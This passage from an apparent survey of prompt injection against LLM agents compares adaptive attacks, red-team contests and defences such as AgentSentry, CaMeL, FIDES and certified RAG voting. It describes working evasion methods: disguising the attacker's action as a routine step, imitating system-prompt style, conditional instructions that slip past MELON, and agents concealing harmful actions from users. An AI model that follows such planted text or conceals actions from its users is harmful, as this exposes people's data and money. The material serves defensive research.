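Fixed attacks can also overstate how well a defence works. Zhao and colleagues added a filter and a set of rules for tool calls to OpenClaw, and no LivePI attack then succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. In ordinary work, the defence sent only 8 of 899 tool calls for human approval and blocked one. But the researchers had written seven of the rules to protect the resources that LivePI attacks, and they do not claim that the defence gives general protection. A real attacker blocked by those rules could change the attack and try again.

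## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the planted text to get past a particular defence. Fixed benchmarks don't include such attacks. The defences described here try to make the model ignore planted instructions or to remove those instructions before the model acts on them.

### Teaching the model to ignore planted instructions

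The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from outside text, along with instructions on how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model keeps following it.

Other defences change the model through training. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by trust, from the developer down to tool results. Developers train the model on examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. StruQ is similar but focuses on the boundary between the prompt and the data. It trains the model to continue the original task when the data contains planted instructions.

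In preference training, each such example has two responses, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Researchers used this method to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, which followed only 2% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Screening and cleaning the context

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that labels text as safe or suspicious before the main model uses it. Developers train it on harmless prompts and known attacks. It requires no change to the main model, but it can block harmless text and may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

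Two other defences rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails to repeat it, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the outside text, since the runs have nothing else in common.

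Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, developed a defence that removes planted instructions and lets the agent continue. Suppose the Alderwick assistant reads a page about the footbridge and then proposes to open the user's bank statement. AgentSentry pauses before the tool call and runs the step again without carrying out any action. In one rerun, it replaces the user's request with a fixed question asking whether the page tries to direct the agent, and if so, which passages do this and what action they call for. It deletes those passages and repeats the step with the user's original request. The main score is

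$$S=\hat p(a\mid\text{request, original page})-\hat p(a\mid\text{request, cleaned page})$$

where a is the proposed action and p̂ is the share of reruns in which the agent proposes it. Opening the bank statement disappears once the passage has gone, so S is 1. Emailing the bridge's opening date to the colleague survives the cleaning, so S is 0. The software intervenes if S is positive and the action called for by the suspicious passages also disappears when it deletes them. It also tracks these scores over three steps, in case the planted text takes effect gradually, and then continues from the cleaned page.

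Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with other defences on 949 AgentDojo cases, using three kinds of fixed attack. The table shows average results for Qwen3-Max, the newest of their three models. AttriGuard is another defence that reruns steps to find out what caused a tool call.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks wrongly interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
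| None | 33.2% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Markers around outside text | 28.1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| Repeating the request | 29.8% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Classifier | 17.9% | 30.2% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 1.7% | 41.1% | 14.4% |
| AttriGuard | 7.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 82.5% | 4.1% |

AgentSentry also stopped every attack with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although with GPT-4o it completed only 1.8 percentage points more user tasks than AttriGuard. Much of the benefit to the user comes from cleaning the page. In one part of the benchmark, a version that stopped work at each alarm completed 55% of the tasks under attack, compared with 92% for the full version. However, the extra runs increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 seconds to 38 and used two and a half times as many tokens.

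The defence did less well in harder tests. When planted text had to persist through long tasks or in the agent's memory, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The other two gave a false email address as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for the software to find. For the same reason, cleaning would leave a false opening date on the Alderwick page. Nineteen working attacks is a small sample compared with the hundreds of attempts other researchers have allowed an attacker on a single case.

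### Attacks built for each defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks all follow the same cycle: propose some text, try it on the defended system, score the result, and use the best attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways:

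- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable and used them on only one defence, against jailbreaks.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model. It gets five attempts per session, sees the system's output and a score after each one, and learns from the sessions that go best. It also receives the part of the research paper that explains the defence.
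- In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts while another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search can query the system up to 800 times per case.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

The table compares a standard fixed attack with the search method on 80 AgentDojo cases. The utility figures are for runs without an attack.

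| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
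| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case, but the search succeeded in three quarters of them. An attack success rate of zero on a fixed benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. The search also needed few attempts. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection but cut the agent's utility almost in half.

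Many successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step needed to complete the user's task, such as logging a request before showing a list of guests, rather than telling the model to abandon the task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's action as part of that request. A classifier also has little to detect, because genuine office documents describe such procedures too.

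Training models to resist attacks failed for a related reason. The reinforcement learning attack made StruQ's model produce the attacker's phrase in every case tested, mostly by imitating the style of a system prompt. This fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models judge the source of a text partly by its style. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the search raised the attack success rate from the reported 2% to 96%. The model had learned to resist the kinds of attack in its training examples, but the search found other kinds.

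The secret tests also failed. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases when it had no information about how MELON worked. With that information, it wrote instructions that applied only if the agent was doing something other than summarising, so the agent didn't follow them in MELON's second run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model redefined the user's task instead of replacing it, and the test didn't detect the change.

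People did even better than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of case and defence that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each case and the search had one run. The best single participant succeeded in 75%.

Some defences made success rarer. MELON cut the success rate, meaning the share of submissions that succeeded, from 11.1% to 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode. This is a large improvement against an attacker with one attempt, but it didn't stop people who could keep trying. With Spotlighting, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, though this may reflect who attempted each version rather than harm from the markers.

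Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help, including the classifiers' confidence scores. They argue that a defence should hold even then, because security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They didn't test designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any outside text, because most of the attacks would have failed automatically.

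### Two public contests

A contest brings in more people, with more varied ideas, than a research team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%. A session could include several attempts, so these rates make the models look weaker than the rate per attempt, which was about 3.4% across the whole contest.

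The organisers then reran a selection of the attacks. With ten queries for each forbidden behaviour, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the contest. These attacks had already proved effective, so the result applies to an attacker who has a collection of working attacks rather than one starting from nothing.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest devoted to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and also hid this from the user in its final answer. In one, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the planted text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out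 of the summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools through text (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%).

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because the attack must also be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. An attacker who wants money or data may not care whether the user finds out afterwards.

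Even a low success rate left many scenarios open to attack. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had worked against the vulnerable Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. An attacker can therefore benefit from practising on a strong model even when targeting a different one. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which described the agent's surroundings as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

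The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which followed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this difference arose because the set contained attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the contest, more capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and could have been due to chance.

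### Results from Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic publishes system cards, long documents that describe how it tested each new model. The results vary so much with the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards (protections added around the model) that a single percentage means little. The table combines Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 with those that VentureBeat took from the system card for Opus 4.6.

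| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment | On, improved version | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

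The table shows that the same model can resist every attack in one setting and fail often in another, and that safeguards helped much more in the browser test than against 200 attempts on the graphical interface. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5, because the browser rates are the share of all attacks encountered that succeeded, while the 200-attempt rates for the graphical interface are the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

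Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That claim concerns Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent might not be as well protected, even with the same model.

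On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. The Decoder reports 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Gaps of less than a percentage point on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. The 5.2 models came out in November 2026, so none of the figures above describe Anthropic's newest release.

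A developer also chooses which of its results to emphasise. In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted what was then the best result on the Gray Swan benchmark and said the model resisted attacks on agents about as well as its predecessors. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Both could be accurate, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse in another setting. The analysis also found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

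### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it works 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 10% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. An attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts against a model that is ten times more resistant, which may take very little effort if each attempt is an email.

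The meaning of a published rate also depends on what it measures. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that the attacker can break within 200 attempts, the model is far safer.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in one scenario and never in another, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success in the first scenario and none in the second. The average is 43%, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance.

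The figures for Opus 4.6 show this effect. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, yet all 200 failed in about a fifth of the cases without safeguards. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the formula predicts that Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would grow to about 3% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The formula shows why repeated attempts are a concern, but it can't give the risk for a particular product, so a developer has to measure the rate at the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

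### What a real attacker can see and try

Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had advantages that a stranger usually lacks. They could read the conversation that preceded the planted text, knew which tool call they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Someone emailing a company they didn't know would have to guess what its assistant was doing, which tools it had and what they were called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

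Feedback is also harder to get outside a contest. An attacker who tries to steal data knows the attack worked when the data arrives. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the model ignored the instruction, a filter removed it, or the assistant never opened the message. The search method used by Nasr and colleagues depended on more detailed feedback than success or failure, because those two outcomes alone would not have shown which failed attempts were promising.

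But an attacker can often test the text elsewhere and plant only the finished version. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot or install the same agent as the target, plant text in their own mailbox, and revise it until it works. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, which one person with an ordinary account could make. If the target's product is private, attacks developed on another strong model may still work on it.

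Attackers can also make many attempts with little effort. One email can go to thousands of people, and each assistant that reads it gives the attacker another chance. A popular web page can reach many assistants in the same way. These chances are not independent if all the assistants run the same model, but the users' requests and tools differ, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a low success rate is still a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside texts a day.

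A public fact-checker is unusually easy to practise attacking, because it has to accept claims from strangers and it publishes its verdicts. After each verdict, the attacker can change a planted page or reword the claim and ask again. The operator could limit repeated questions about the same claim, but this would also inconvenience the public, because many people ask about the same rumour when it starts to spread.

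## System designs that limit what planted text can do

An attacker with enough attempts can usually find text that gets past a model's training and any filters around it. Some developers assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what a fooled model can do. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold no matter how persuasive the text is.

### Fewer permissions and human approval

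The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, a fact-checker that reads public pages doesn't need access to a mailbox. A sandbox applies the same idea to the programs an agent runs and confines them to a fixed list of files and websites. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A fixed list also doesn't control how the agent uses its access. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that requesting a public web address is usually harmless, unless the address contains private data.

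Many products instead ask the user to approve each risky action, which helps only if the user reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

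The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That check relies on a classifier, so it can't guarantee safety either. It missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research helped design against it. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of the individual requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, more meaningful questions, though they may have disliked the plans for reasons unrelated to security.

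### Separate models for planning and reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never processes outside text. That text goes to the reader, which has no tools. Software stores the reader's output in a variable, such as "summary-1". The planner can direct the software to display or send that variable, but never sees its contents.

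*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that isolate untrusted text to some degree. In one, the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads anything. In another, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file contains an invoice. An instruction planted in one file can make that file's answer wrong, but it can't reach the models reading the other files.

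Even with the two models separated, planted text can still change the data the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the model that reads them return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

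### How CaMeL checks a plan

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The planner sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, which fetches the email, has the reader extract Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
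2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The reader looks at the email and returns an address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value, recording its source and who may read it. The email came from outside, so the address extracted from it gets an untrusted tag too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. Fetching an email is always allowed. Sending one is allowed only if the recipient is trusted, and for an unknown address the system can ask the user.

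Planted text can still make the reader return a false address, but it can't change the tag on that address, because no model writes the tags.

### Labels for trust and privacy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in FIDES, an agent developed at Microsoft. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent produces z from x and y, z counts as trusted only if both x and y do, and

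$$\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

FIDES combines two basic policies. The first allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to the decision and supplied the details. The second allows the agent to send data d to a group of recipients R only if

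$$R\subseteq\text{readers}(d)$$

so that everyone who receives the data has permission to read it.

CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time and may read a variable's contents. If the variable is untrusted, every step the planner chooses afterwards is untrusted too, and the first policy blocks consequential actions. To avoid this, the planner can have the reader return only a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. Such an answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a developer may let the planner act on it.

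### One web page and one email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the council's page about the Alderwick footbridge and email a summary if the page says the bridge is closed. The planner might write:

```
page = fetch(council_page)
closed = reader("Is the bridge closed?", page, answer="yes or no")
if closed:
    summary = reader("Summarise this page", page)
    send_email(to=user_address, body=summary)
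```

The page, the answer and the summary are all public and untrusted, while the user's address is trusted. In this example, the policy allows an email if the recipient's address is trusted and the recipient may read everything in the message. An attacker who has altered the page could then try several things:

| Aim of the planted text | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the user's bank statement to a stranger | Blocked, because the plan never opens the statement and the reader has no tools |
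| Send the summary to an address on the page | Blocked, because the plan uses the user's address. If the plan took an address from the page, the policy would stop the email |
| End the summary with "marmalade" | Allowed |
| Change the opening year from 1931 to 1913 | Allowed |
| Put a link to a fraudulent site in the summary | Allowed, unless another rule forbids links from untrusted text |
| Trigger a needless email, or prevent a necessary one | Allowed, because the page determines the yes-or-no answer |

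Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. A policy requiring the text of every message to be trusted would also block honest summaries of web pages.

### Exactly what the guarantee covers

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as the agent staying within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text may affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but can't add a branch. The second part is that every tool call must satisfy the policy.

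Planted text therefore can't cause an action that the policy forbids, even if it completely controls the reader, provided that the labels are right, the software works correctly and no action bypasses the check. It can still cause harmful actions that the policy allows, and a summary or verdict can still be false.

The labels alone are little help to a fact-checker, because the council's correct date and an attacker's false one both come from the web, so both are labelled untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. A record of sources could help a fact-checker find every verdict that relied on a page later found to be false, but it can't show that the page is false.

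The conditions can also fail. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and emails a stranger if it is still true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays public and the policy allows the email. The stranger can then infer that the balance isn't low. A planner that hasn't read the attacker's text is unlikely to write such a program, so this is probably more a flaw in the guarantee than an easy attack.

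A more practical problem is that planted text can become an instruction when one protected agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents handled this text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email to its plan.

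The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks that did not adapt to the defense rarely exploited the weakness, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

Another limitation of CaMeL is that its policies check each tool call at the moment it happens. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, such as a ban on sending any email after opening a bank statement.

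### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The attack count excludes those that the benchmark wrongly counted as successes.

| Design | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
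| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy stopped every attack in both designs, but it made the ordinary agent nearly useless in the Slack setting, where reading almost any message made its later decisions untrusted. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text in variables, but it did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often misused those variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that multi-CaMeL reduced stronger models' performance less.

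One account describes CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but Garby and colleagues found a large loss when they reran it with policies. CaMeL blocked every attack in the bank runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of the ordinary bank tasks, about half as many as without policies. They also cite another team's comparison, in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

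Fixing the plan in advance provides much of the security by itself. Garby and colleagues judged that in 97 of the 144 combinations of bank task and attack, the attack required a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. Stopping the attack in the other 47 depended on the policy. Their agent, Randori, runs on a small programming language whose tracking rules have computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many bank tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

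Randori avoids CaMeL's losses by letting the planner declare, before any outside text arrives, that it will accept certain untrusted data. Both successful attacks exploited this exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exception, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer do legitimate tasks of this kind. A real bill and a fake one would come from the same file, so tracking where the data came from can't tell them apart.

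In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the model works with reference numbers and short summaries in place of private data, and a separate program carries out its actions. That program accepts an approval only for the exact request that the policy checked, so changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval. With GPT-4o mini, this design reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%.

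### Counting the approvals

Comparisons like these can make information-flow control look worse than it is. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that real products rarely let an unprotected agent act freely. The products ask the user to approve consequential actions, so a fair comparison should count those requests. With labels, the software needs to ask for approval only when an action would break the policy.

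The researchers measured this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked for approval of every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for the researchers' own agent, Prudentia. Prudentia builds on FIDES but gives the planner the policies, so that the planner can look for a way to do the task that complies with them.

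Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This is less tiring, but a mistake does more damage because it marks everything in the email as trusted.

*Flowsh*, from November 2026, extends labels to the command line, where one short command can start other programs with unpredictable effects. The software runs each command in isolation and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back file changes until it has checked them against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because data cannot be recalled once a server has received it.

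Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office and research tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a set of programming tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of 19 attacks succeeded when the agent ran without approvals, even if the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after reading the planted text.

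Copying only part of such a design may achieve little. *INFUSE* added a simplified CaMeL-style check to an agent that used the command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. The check did not include CaMeL's interpreter and reader, so the result is weak evidence about the full system.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Planning in advance suits tasks whose steps are known from the start. In other tasks, the steps depend on what the agent finds, such as when it has to handle whatever requests are in today's email. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as this type, but about 43% of its bank and Slack tasks.

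Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are an extreme case, because each click depends on what has just appeared. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out a response to every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

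It also gave attackers more branches to exploit. Plans for web tasks usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. When the agent tried to close the notice, it went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Rules about tools are hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file.

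Research is open-ended too, since one page often suggests the next search. A fact-checker that writes all its questions at the start, as InFact does, and gives each page to an isolated reader might miss a lead such as the satirical origin of the Sean Connery letter. For a checker that handles only public material, it may be better to let the planner read freely and give it no tools except search and page retrieval. The only consequential thing it can then do is publish a verdict, which has to depend on what it has read.

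### Certified voting

Another kind of design limits how much a few planted passages can change an answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups and has a model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

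The simplest version treats each passage as one vote. Suppose ten passages about the Alderwick footbridge split 8 to 2 in favour of 1931. If an attacker replaces two of them, the worst result is 6 to 4, so 1931 still wins. Replacing three can produce a 5–5 tie. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the leader is certain to survive m replacements when

$$a-m>b+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a-b>2m$$

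This is a certificate, meaning a proof that covers every attack of that size, whatever the planted passages contain. It holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

Written answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within an answer. The model then writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

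On the RealtimeQA question set, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, and they could certify none of its answers. An attack might still fail on the uncertified questions, which the proof doesn't cover. In practice, RobustRAG reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG and of planted instructions from over 90% to about 10%. These tests mainly involved one planted passage among ten.

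The guarantee fails once planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person couldn't then find the right answer from the passages alone. They expect attackers to control only a few of the top results in a web search, which is reasonable for a popular subject but less so for a new rumour. Fact2Fiction's planted passages made up most of what DEFAME retrieved. Newer methods such as *RAGSentinel* and *PRA-RAG* (2026) combine passages by comparing their vectors, but they also rely on most passages being genuine. With 20% of the passages planted, *PRA-RAG* reports 68% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate for one small model.

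As with the ADMIT attack, voting can backfire when genuine passages settle only part of a claim. Suppose three of ten passages support a claim, none refutes it and seven are undecided. An attacker who replaces two of the supporting passages with ones that refute the claim wins the vote by 2 to 1.

A certificate also protects the majority's answer when it is wrong. If eight of ten passages repeat the Connery letter as fact and two expose it as satire, the majority answer will be that the letter is real, even without an attacker. Replacing two of the eight with accurate corrections won't change that answer.

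## Case reports from deployed products

Most of the attacks described so far took place in test systems. Case reports describe attacks on products that people already use, with the vendor's filters and permissions in place. They can show that an attack works all the way from the planted text to the stolen data or wrong answer. Researchers choose which products to examine and mostly publish what worked, so these reports don't measure how often such attacks are tried or how often they succeed.

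| Product | Entry point | What the attacker planted | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | An email | Instructions | Researchers |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak), 2025 | An email | Instructions | Researchers |
| Cursor, 2025 | The description of a tool | Instructions | Researchers |
| ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, 2026 | A web page | False statements | A journalist |
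| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | A forged click | No text | Researchers |
| Binance's internal AI tool, 2026 | An employee's hijacked computer | No text, as far as is known | Thieves |

### EchoLeak: an email to an office assistant

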